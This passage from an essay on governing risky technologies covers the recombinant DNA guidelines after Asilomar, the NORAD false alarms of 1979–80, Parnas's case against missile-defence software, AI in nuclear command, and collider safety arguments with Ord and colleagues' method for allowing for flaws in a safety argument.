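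The guidelines applied only to laboratories that received NIH money, though other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies chose to comply. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to extend them by law, but none reached a vote in either house. Some towns acted on their own. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH rules, with a few additions.

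Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, writes that within six months the rules clearly needed revising. But they included no procedure for changes, and they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years while officials dealt with hearings, environmental impact statements and lawsuits. In one suit, the plaintiff tried to stop an experiment designed to measure the risks, but a court refused to block it in March 1978. Blocking it would have kept the precautions in place by preventing anyone from finding out whether they were necessary.

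### Relaxing the rules as evidence arrived

In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about K-12. They agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In January 1978 virologists met at Ascot, England, to consider the experiments with animal viruses that Berg's committee had deferred. They concluded that growing a virus's DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so.

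Foreign competition added pressure to relax the American rules. By late 1977 French officials had allowed researchers to put adenovirus DNA into bacteria in a P3 laboratory, while American rules still required a P4 laboratory for the same work. John Tooze, an official of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), told an NIH hearing that December that the American rules were too strict. *The New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that Americans could not.

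The NIH issued its revision in December 1978. It lowered containment for most experiments, exempted the least hazardous ones and suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. In 1976 the burden of proof had rested on the experimenters. The NIH also set up a procedure for further changes, with 30 days' public notice and an open committee meeting each time. Judith Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, lists the changes that followed:

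- In January 1980 the NIH lowered physical containment for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies.
- In November 1980 it lowered containment for other hosts.
- In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12.
- In February 1982 its advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a simpler set of rules, which took effect that April. The committee had considered making the guidelines voluntary, but they stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

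The first relaxations relied on expert judgement about a familiar organism more than on direct tests. EMBO's researchers later ran a direct test, joining DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, to other DNA and measuring how well the products infected mouse cells. None was as infective as polyoma DNA alone, and most were much less so. Cassata and de Chadarevian point out that EMBO had wanted such experiments partly to get the rules loosened, so it had an interest in the result. But a British government advisory group had approved the protocol, and laboratories outside EMBO took part.

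Talbot reports that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm. This is strong evidence that the ordinary experiments were safe, as many of them had gone on for years under light rules. It is much weaker evidence about work with toxin genes and dangerous pathogens, because the NIH had prohibited or tightly controlled it.

### Did the restrictions delay human insulin?

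Human insulin was the first medicine made with recombinant DNA. Eli Lilly, the largest American insulin maker, had been extracting the hormone from the pancreases of pigs and cattle and worried that the supply would run short. The dates below come mainly from *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* (1983), by Irving Johnson, a Lilly vice-president.

| Date | Restrictions | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
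| July 1974 | Berg's committee calls for the moratorium | Lilly halts its recombinant DNA work |
| February 1975 | Asilomar conference | |
| June 1976 | NIH guidelines | Lilly's work resumes "vigorously" |
| September 1978 | 1976 guidelines still in force | Genentech's success in making human insulin in bacteria becomes public |
| January 1979 | Looser guidelines take effect | |
| July 1980 | Containment for K-12 already lowered | Clinical trials begin in Britain |
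| May 1982 | Simplified guidelines in force | Lilly applies for US approval |
| October 1982 | | US approval |

Lilly stopped even though the committee had not asked anyone to defer work with ordinary animal genes. The pause lasted at least seven months, or almost two years if it ended only with the NIH guidelines, which Johnson treats as the end of the moratorium. The pause may have delayed insulin by less than that, because chemists still had to build the gene.

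The rules also affected which team won. Genentech, a new Californian company working for Lilly, used a gene that chemists had synthesised, so it contained no unknown DNA. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* reports that tighter legal restrictions hampered a rival team at Harvard, which worked with cloned genes. Genentech still succeeded while the strict 1976 guidelines were in force.

Irving Johnson complains most about the 10-litre limit, which ruled out industrial production. He says the figure was based on the volume a laboratory centrifuge could conveniently handle, and that nobody had suggested a larger volume of a safe organism was more dangerous. But the Asilomar statement had called large-scale work riskier, though it gave no evidence. The limit may have slowed Lilly after 1978, but the company also had to work out how to purify the product, build factories and run trials.

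The Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in five months, compared with an average of 30.5 months for new medicines. Writing for the Genetic Literacy Project (2022), an official who led the review recalls that his team was ready after four months. His supervisor refused, fearing that people would accuse the agency of rushing if anything went wrong.

Restrictions on research probably delayed human insulin by a few months to two years. Diabetics meanwhile used animal insulin, which kept them alive but caused bad reactions in some patients. The same delay to a treatment with no substitute would have done far more harm. The restrictions probably hindered basic research more than insulin development, since many American laboratories lacked the P4 facilities they needed for work on viruses. The new European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-containment facility that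 soon became obsolete.

### Regret, and who was in the room

James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it. He attacked the restrictions as a response to dangers that nobody had shown to exist. The signatories had admitted that lack of evidence from the start, so it cannot by itself show that they were wrong to stop. Fredrickson concedes that people might one day see the affair as a "social aberration", but maintains that uncertainty about a risk is a compelling reason for caution. There was also a practical reason for a pause. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that biochemists were doing much of the early work, and they had less experience than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms.

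Some of the restrictions were nonetheless avoidable. Fredrickson, a regulator, and Irving Johnson, a manufacturer, agree that the planners consulted too few experts on infection. These experts already had good reasons to doubt that K-12 could start an epidemic. If Berg's group had consulted more of them before Asilomar, the rules might have been looser from the start. The seven-month halt did little harm compared with the thirty months in which the NIH could not correct its own guidelines.

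Other critics object that scientists with a stake in the research decided how dangerous it was. When biologists met at Asilomar again in 2025, an open statement reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) urged that scientists not regulate themselves. The objection applies more to the original conference than to the oversight that followed. By 1979 the NIH committee had 25 voting members, and at least six had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. The members of the Cambridge board also reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, which is evidence against the assumption that outsiders would have banned the work.

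The complaint about what the conference left out is harder to answer. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), says that the organisers excluded human genetic engineering and possible abuses of the research, and discussed "the means, not the ends". The programme did include a session on ethical and legal concerns. But Inf'OGM (2025) reports that the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in the same year that nobody had explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, much of the public understood genetic engineering to mean altering human beings.

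A narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree within four days, and the NIH committee later took up some of the omitted questions. In April 1983 it agreed to help the agency respond to *Splicing Life*, a report that had suggested the committee review plans to transfer genes into people. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts that a working group met in June and December, then recommended that the committee help oversee the first attempts. The committee did much less about deliberate misuse, which the use of weakened bacteria could not prevent. The organisers had left out biological weapons because the 1972 convention banning them seemed to have dealt with the problem. In June 1982 the committee declined to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA in such weapons, on the ground that the convention already covered it. The Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, was secretly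 violating it at the time.

### Could scientists do it again?

More than 300 people attended the anniversary meeting in February 2025, including regulators, artists, business people and 60 younger researchers. Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports that the historian Luis Campos opened it by describing three ways people remember 1975: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of science, or as an elite's attempt to escape regulation.

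Rather than choose between them or issue a joint statement, participants spent three months drafting separate appeals, which they called entreaties. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 won support from at least a tenth of attendees. One condemned biological weapons, a subject the 1975 organisers had avoided.

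Several participants wanted to reuse the idea of matching safeguards to risk. They discussed safety levels for organisms released into soil or water, and graded access to the biological data used to train AI models. They also heard that such controls can fail easily. The developers of Evo 2, a model that designs genetic sequences, had left known human viruses out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had trained the model on those viruses and posted the altered version online. In 1975, by contrast, only a handful of laboratories could do the disputed experiments, and most depended on public grants that an agency could withdraw.

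Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, published in September 2026, cites Asilomar while arguing that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Commercial interests were also present in the 1970s. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, both signatories of the letter, applied for a patent on their technique the year they signed it. Some European biologists suspected that the Americans were using the moratorium to keep others out while exploiting their own lead. Even so, Lilly stopped work, and most companies later followed rules they were not legally required to follow.

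Companies had little to lose at first. In 1975 even optimists thought commercial use was a decade away, according to a remark in *Nature* that Irving Johnson quotes. The US Supreme Court did not rule that engineered organisms could be patented until June 1980, by which time the NIH was already loosening its rules. So nobody found out whether companies would keep to a voluntary halt that cost them sales. The French adenovirus experiments suggest that even publicly funded scientists would not have held back for long once a rival country moved ahead. A similar halt still looks possible among a few publicly funded laboratories with no product close to sale. Governments would probably have to enforce a halt where companies are already competing for customers.

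## Missile defence software that could not be tested

Biologists relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA as thousands of laboratories used it without harm. Engineers cannot build up a similar record for software meant for a nuclear war, because the war would be its first full test. This problem became a matter of public dispute in 1985, when the US government was studying a computer-controlled defence against Soviet missiles. The government already relied on computers to detect an attack, and they had raised several false alarms.

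### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, ran the warning centre inside a mountain in Colorado. Satellites detected the heat of missile engines, and radars tracked the missiles. NORAD's computers analysed the signals and sent the results to command posts at the Pentagon, the Pentagon's backup site and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. A missile from Soviet territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner.

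On 9 November 1979, screens at all four posts showed what looked like a full-scale Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says operators recognised the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos. The pattern was convincing because it came from a simulation of such a strike. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) explains that NORAD had been testing software on its live computers when the exercise data reached the real displays. Nobody managed to reproduce the fault, and NORAD's commander was unsure whether a person or a computer had caused it.

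Bomber crews boarded their planes, missile crews went on the highest alert, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that after six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles and leaders decided against retaliation. The agreement between four sets of screens was weak evidence of an attack because they had all received the same faulty data, whereas the satellites provided an independent check.

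NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but officials had refused for lack of money. The military later spent $16 million on an off-site copy of the system so that programmers no longer had to test on the live one, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

The next false alarm from a computer fault to reach senior commanders came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. Screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more eighteen seconds later. Staff rang NORAD, which had detected nothing, and the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles approaching. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed a submarine attack. The Senate investigation *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater,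 1980) gives three reasons why staff decided within minutes that the data were false: the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent out NORAD's messages. To check its lines, NORAD constantly transmitted messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault and reproduced the false warning, which sent bomber crews to start their engines again. In later tests, engineers could not make the suspected chip fail.

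NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings to check its lines. It also added software that checked each outgoing message against the original data, and a screen that showed what NORAD was sending to the other posts. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data, under most conditions, with data direct from the sensors before alerting crews. These changes dealt with known faults, but Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned President Carter that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony given a few years after the alarms, reports that false events were still occurring.

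During one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, came within a minute of phoning the president to discuss retaliation. An aide had told him first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Of the two figures, only 2,200 supports the June date, because the chip was then turning zeros into twos.

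Starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution on weak evidence because crews could shut them down minutes later, whereas nobody could recall a launched missile. In 1979 the Pentagon's war plan had a new option to launch land-based missiles while an attack was under way. William Odom, the aide who phoned Brzezinski, argued against a rapid launch because the warning systems were "just not good enough", according to the National Security Archive (2019).

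Even a reversible alert carries some danger if the other side notices it. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have launched bombers, or done worse, if the false data had arrived during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. By Steel's consistency test, an alert that might provoke an attack needs better evidence than one the other side cannot see.

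### Parnas's case against trusting the software

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, became known as Star Wars. Its planners imagined weapons in orbit and on the ground that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The software would have to detect the attack, track every object, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which targets they had destroyed. It would have only a few minutes to act before each missile released about ten warheads, and perhaps 40 seconds at the end of the warheads' flight.

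The programme's managers set up an advisory panel on computing that included David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years. He resigned on 28 June 1985, within weeks of joining, and sent the managers eight short essays. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting the finished system. This put the burden of proof on the builders, so he did not need to show that the software would fail.

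He first argued that the programmers could not know the conditions in which the software would have to work. Software that aims weapons contains assumptions about how targets move and how they appear to sensors, but the Soviet Union could change its missiles or decoys on the day of the attack. It could also attack the defence itself, so nobody could predict which satellites and communication links would still be working.

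No one could test the whole missile defence system under realistic conditions, because that would require something like a nuclear war. By comparison, even a small change to an aircraft's software goes through ground tests and then flights that closely imitate battle, and combat still exposes bugs that the tests missed.

Other military software becomes reliable because people repair it in use. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and debugging notes covered the walls of computer trucks that had served in Vietnam. Missile defence software could not be repaired this way, because an attack would be over before anyone could find a bug.

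Parnas's last premise is that a successful test of software is weak evidence of how it will behave in untested cases. In most older branches of engineering, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output. An engineer who knows how far a beam bends under one tonne and under two can predict how far it will bend under one and a half. A program can behave correctly in two cases and fail completely in a third that lies between them, because a single changed condition may send it down a different path. If its behaviour depends on 64 yes-or-no conditions, they can combine in about 18 billion billion ways, and testing them all at a million a second would take roughly 585,000 years. Large programs also have little of the repetition that makes computer chips easier to test. Chips have enormous numbers of states too, but engineers build them largely from repeated copies of small circuits,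 which they can test exhaustively.

Ordinary software has this last problem too, but people manage it by testing the software in realistic conditions and repairing it for years. Missile defence software could not have been tested or repaired this way, which makes the four premises much stronger together than separately.

### Which premises the replies answer

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, continued without Parnas. Its report, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), accepted much of his case. The members wrote that all large software contains errors, that nobody could run a full-scale test short of war, and that the contractors' designs they had seen were not feasible. But they blamed those designs for relying on tight central coordination.

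The panel proposed dividing the defence into small battle groups of satellites that would each choose their own targets. Without central coordination, two groups might shoot at the same missile, but the panel's preliminary simulations suggested that this would require only about 20% more shots. An error in one group would not spread to the others, and engineers could test each group separately and infer how the whole system would perform. The panel compared this inference to one made when testing offensive missiles. If 16 out of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can assume that about 80% will do so in a war, since one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* also argued that many small computers would be less vulnerable to catastrophic failure than one central system.

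The inference depends on the groups failing independently. If ten groups each have a one-in-ten chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they all run the same program and fail only when a new kind of decoy defeats it, they fail together, and the chance is one in ten. The panel suggested having different companies build different groups so that the groups would not share errors. That would help with programming mistakes, but the companies would probably rely on the same intelligence about Soviet decoys and could all be wrong about them.

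A decentralised design partly answers the premises about testing, because smaller programs have fewer states and a test of one group is more realistic than a test of a simulated whole. However, the panel still wanted some coordination between groups to stop too many warheads converging on one area, and admitted that only simulation could test it. It also wanted to feed simulated attacks into satellites already in service, although exercise data on a live system had caused the alarm of November 1979. Decentralisation does not help designers predict what the attacker will do, and it does not create time for repairs. The panel proposed to deal with errors in battle by building a system that could tolerate them, which is easier when designers know what kinds of error to expect.

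Another reply was that the defence did not need to be reliable. The panel expected early versions to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. Two of its members, Cohen and Seitz, later stressed in *Star Wars Software* (1986) that their report was technical and did not propose a policy of deterrence. The argument is still reasonable, because an attacker may hesitate over a defence that has only a fair chance of working. But it does not refute Parnas's premises, and accepting it means giving up Reagan's goal. A country that cannot trust its defence must still rely on the threat of retaliation, and its rival may respond to the uncertainty by building more missiles, as Parnas expected.

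Other supporters thought that enough effort would solve the problem. SAILDART (1985), an archive of computer files from Stanford, includes a draft reply from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, which predicts that "a determined effort by first class people has excellent chances of success". That might justify more research, but it gives no reason to trust the result. The programme ended in 1993 without producing the defence Reagan had described, so no attack ever tested the argument. Parnas's caution was a good reason not to depend on the software, but a weaker reason to stop studying the problem, since research exposed nobody to a failed defence unless leaders began to act as if the defence worked.

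### What a proof can establish

Mathematical proof seems the obvious alternative when tests can cover only a few cases. A programmer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do, and proves that the program meets it for every permitted input. A valid proof covers all 18 billion billion combinations, but published proofs can contain errors.

Parnas objected in 1985 that the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof for the roughly 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system.

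His objection about specifications applies to software of any size. A proof relates a program to a specification, both of which are mathematical objects. It cannot show that the specification describes the world correctly, which is a factual question. In 1960 a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Suppose its specification had been to report any large object rising over the horizon. A program that met this specification perfectly would still have raised the alarm, because nobody had thought to exclude the Moon.

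The later false alarms fit the same pattern. Software that correctly displays incoming data will also display a simulated attack, unless its specification requires it to check the data's source. Proofs also usually assume that the hardware works, but a hardware failure caused the false alarms of June 1980. Parnas had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer despite a hardware failure, and it rested on extremely unrealistic assumptions.

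### An engineer's refusal to take part

Parnas had consulted for the US Navy since the early 1970s and wrote that his objections to this project were purely technical. The Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* describes him as the first scientist hired by the programme who is known to have quit. Some colleagues said he had acted too hastily, since the panel's job was to look for problems and try to solve them.

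Some people told Parnas privately that the software could not be built but that the money would support good research. He questioned whether it was honest to accept money the public had offered in the hope of protection. He also complained that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued. By his own account, membership paid $1,000 a day, so he was arguing against his financial interest (Parnas 1988, in *SDI*).

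A resignation does little to reduce a danger if someone else takes the job, and the panel finished its report without Parnas. He achieved more by publishing his reasons, which other engineers could check, and by testifying to Congress that December. Parnas (1987) recalls in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* that he expected to lose all his military contracts immediately, but this did not happen. He said he would refuse to work on nuclear weapons for any country but might still work on other weapons.

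### AI in nuclear command

Governments now must decide how far to trust AI in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry out orders to respond. In 1979, duty officers held 78 conferences to judge whether a detection might threaten North America. An AI model might sort such signals faster and give leaders, who have only a few minutes, more time to think. But developers have no data from a real nuclear attack, so they would have to train and test the model partly on simulations. Those simulations would contain the designers' guesses about the enemy, so Parnas's first premise would apply again.

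The best-known international commitments on human control of nuclear weapons are political statements without inspections to verify them. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

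The American, British and French promise is broader because it also covers the information that leaders receive. The agreement between Biden and Xi would allow a president to make the final decision based on an AI warning that nobody had checked. Human control can also be minimal. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, could let a few officers in a bunker launch a nuclear strike if they lost contact with their leaders and bombs were exploding.

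Human judgement worked in June 1980 because officers could compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the satellites and radars. If an AI model combined all the sensor data and showed officers only its conclusion, they would have nothing to compare it with. A commitment to human control therefore needs to guarantee officers a separate view of the sensor data and enough time to use it.

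## Collider safety and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

Missile defence software could not be tested in advance under the conditions of the war it was meant for. Particle physicists had better evidence, because collisions like the ones in their machines also happen in nature. They relied on this evidence when people asked whether a collider might destroy the Earth. Other researchers found mistakes in their answers, and three of these researchers developed a general way to judge any claim that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

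### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

A collider accelerates beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and makes them collide. Public concern began in 1999 with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory, 100 km east of New York, was about to start up. Concern later shifted to the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN started up near Geneva in 2008.

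The main fear about RHIC concerned strange matter. Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks, while strange matter also contains strange quarks and might be more stable. A small lump of it, called a strangelet, would attract nuclei if it were negatively charged, and might convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the legal scholar Eric Johnson quotes two physicists on what this would require. Strangelets would have to exist, form fairly stable lumps and carry a negative charge, although theory strongly favours a positive one. RHIC would also have to be able to make them, which the physicists called "exceedingly unlikely".

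Vacuum decay would be even worse. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and probably leave nothing alive.

Black holes became a concern more slowly. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts that physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at short distances. CERN reported in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but nobody had observed. When a pioneer of the theory questioned it in 2004, CERN commissioned a safety argument that did not depend on Hawking radiation.

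### The cosmic-ray argument and its gap

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space. When the most energetic ones hit the atmosphere, the collisions are equivalent to head-on collisions at more than 100 trillion electronvolts (TeV), compared with 14 TeV for the LHC. If collisions like these could destroy a planet or a star, the Earth, the Moon and the visible stars should have disappeared long ago. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983, to argue that colliders would not trigger vacuum decay.

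The cosmic-ray argument is less convincing for objects that would have to settle inside a planet and grow. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so the products of the collision keep moving at close to the speed of light. In a collider, the particles meet head-on, so some products may move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) calculated whether the Earth and Sun would stop black holes made by cosmic rays. A charged black hole would lose energy to the matter around it. The Earth would stop one with a mass of up to about 7 TeV (physicists state such masses as energies), and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. The fact that both have survived is therefore good evidence that charged black holes aren't dangerous. But a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray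 would probably pass straight through, so the Earth and Sun would survive even if slow neutral black holes were deadly.

### How white dwarfs and neutron stars closed the gap

Giddings and Mangano then supposed that Hawking radiation does not exist, that black holes are stable and neutral, and that the Earth traps some of those made at the LHC. A trapped black hole's growth rate would depend on the distance below which gravity becomes unusually strong. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer than the remaining life of the Sun to do serious damage. If it is greater, the damage might come much sooner. With two extra dimensions, their pessimistic estimate was tens of thousands of years.

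White dwarfs and neutron stars, the burnt-out remains of stars, are dense enough to stop neutral black holes that would pass through the Earth. If fast-growing black holes were possible, cosmic rays hitting these stars would have created some, and the black holes would have consumed the stars. With one extra dimension, a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun would last at most a few thousand years, yet astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Giddings and Mangano concluded that the extra dimension cannot affect gravity at distances greater than about 1.5 nanometres. The Earth is safe if that limit is anywhere below 20 nanometres, so the two results together rule out every dangerous value.

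Strong magnetic fields complicate the argument because they drain energy from cosmic rays before they reach a star. Giddings and Mangano therefore chose white dwarfs with weak fields. Neutron stars always have strong fields, so they considered ones with a companion star. Cosmic rays that hit the companion would produce neutral black holes, which the neutron star's magnetism would not affect. Wherever Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they assumed the more dangerous case, as in the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere. They used the fastest plausible growth for black holes in the Earth and the slowest for those in the stars.

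A safety argument for one collider does not automatically cover a more powerful one. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) redid the analysis for a proposed 100 TeV machine and included ways black holes could form in space that earlier work had not considered.

### Kent's objection to a bound of 1 in 50 million

Before RHIC opened, two groups of physicists used evidence from nature to put an upper limit on the risk from strangelets. Brookhaven's reviewers relied on the survival of the Moon. A second group used the rarity of exploding stars, since strangelets from space would collect in stars and destroy them. This group's main upper limit on the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 50 million over RHIC's planned ten years of operation.

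Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that chance by the world's 6 billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The second group had also said that its result made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs. If each carried the maximum risk the result allowed, 1 in 50 million, the Earth would probably be destroyed in that time.

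The Brookhaven reviewers made a worse mistake in the first version of their report, where they described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the phrase and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. According to Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), they also conceded that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties would invalidate every limit based on observation. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval based on the revised report.

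The Moon's survival was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked. The reviewers calculated the level of risk at which cosmic rays would have produced, on average, one dangerous strangelet on the Moon during its history. Even at that level, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival hardly rules out a risk that high.

None of this shows that RHIC was dangerous. The limits were only upper bounds on the risk, which may well have been zero. Kent's test was whether people would go ahead if the risk were as high as the limit. This test is fair when scientists present a limit as sufficient reassurance by itself, as both groups had at first, but too strict when they also have good theoretical arguments. Kent accepted that a careful combination of a limit and such arguments might be enough.

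### What the Earth's survival can show

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Even if vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone discussing the question would live in a region that had so far escaped.

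For strangelets and black holes, Tegmark and Bostrom looked at places whose destruction would not have killed us. The other planets are intact, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. Vacuum decay would reach us as soon as we could see it, so they used the date of the Earth's formation instead, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that such disasters strike a given place less than once in a billion years. Brookhaven's report had suggested that nature would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as a collider, so they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

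In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that a planet's chance of reaching a given age does not depend on when it formed. The Earth's formation date is therefore no evidence about dangers that destroy planets only after they exist, such as asteroids. But Tegmark and Bostrom needed the date only for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region whether or not it contained planets yet. Kent's more damaging objection is that, under the most cautious assumptions in Brookhaven's report, nature's rate might be only ten times the collider's, which would raise the limit on the risk to one in 10 billion per year.

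RHIC had been running for five years before anyone published the survivorship problem, although experts had written and reviewed its safety case.

### Adding the chance of a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used cases like this to argue that a very low reported risk cannot be taken at face value. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead also has to allow for the chance that it is not. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then:

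P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Even with a flaw, the reader thinks catastrophe very unlikely, and again says 1 in 1,000. The total is:

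(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. Lowering the report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. Even if an expert calls a disaster impossible, as Bethe did with atmospheric ignition, only P(X|A) becomes zero, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

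Uncertainty can also lower a risk estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall only very slightly, while it can rise a great deal. Ord and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reported figure should stand, the remaining 10% chance that they are right still raises the risk to about one in 10 million.

The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, which limits the risk of disaster to 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) must then be below 0.15%. They doubt that anyone could defend a figure that low without a substantial argument.

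Physicists can reasonably reply that even if Giddings and Mangano were wrong about white dwarfs, the Earth would be in danger only if there were extra dimensions of the right kind, Hawking radiation did not exist and black holes somehow lost their charge without it. A flaw in a safety argument usually removes a reason to believe that something is safe without providing a reason to believe that it is dangerous. But whether the risk is acceptable depends on the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, and CERN's published safety case did not estimate that probability.

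### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory may be wrong, the model that applies it to the case may leave something out, or someone may have miscalculated. If T, M and C mean that each part is adequate, the chance that the argument is sound is:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

| Where the error lies | Example | A check that might find it |
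|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it | An argument based on a different theory |
| Model | Castle Bravo's designers neglected the lithium-7 in their bomb | A model built separately, or a measurement |
| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric | Repeating the calculation |

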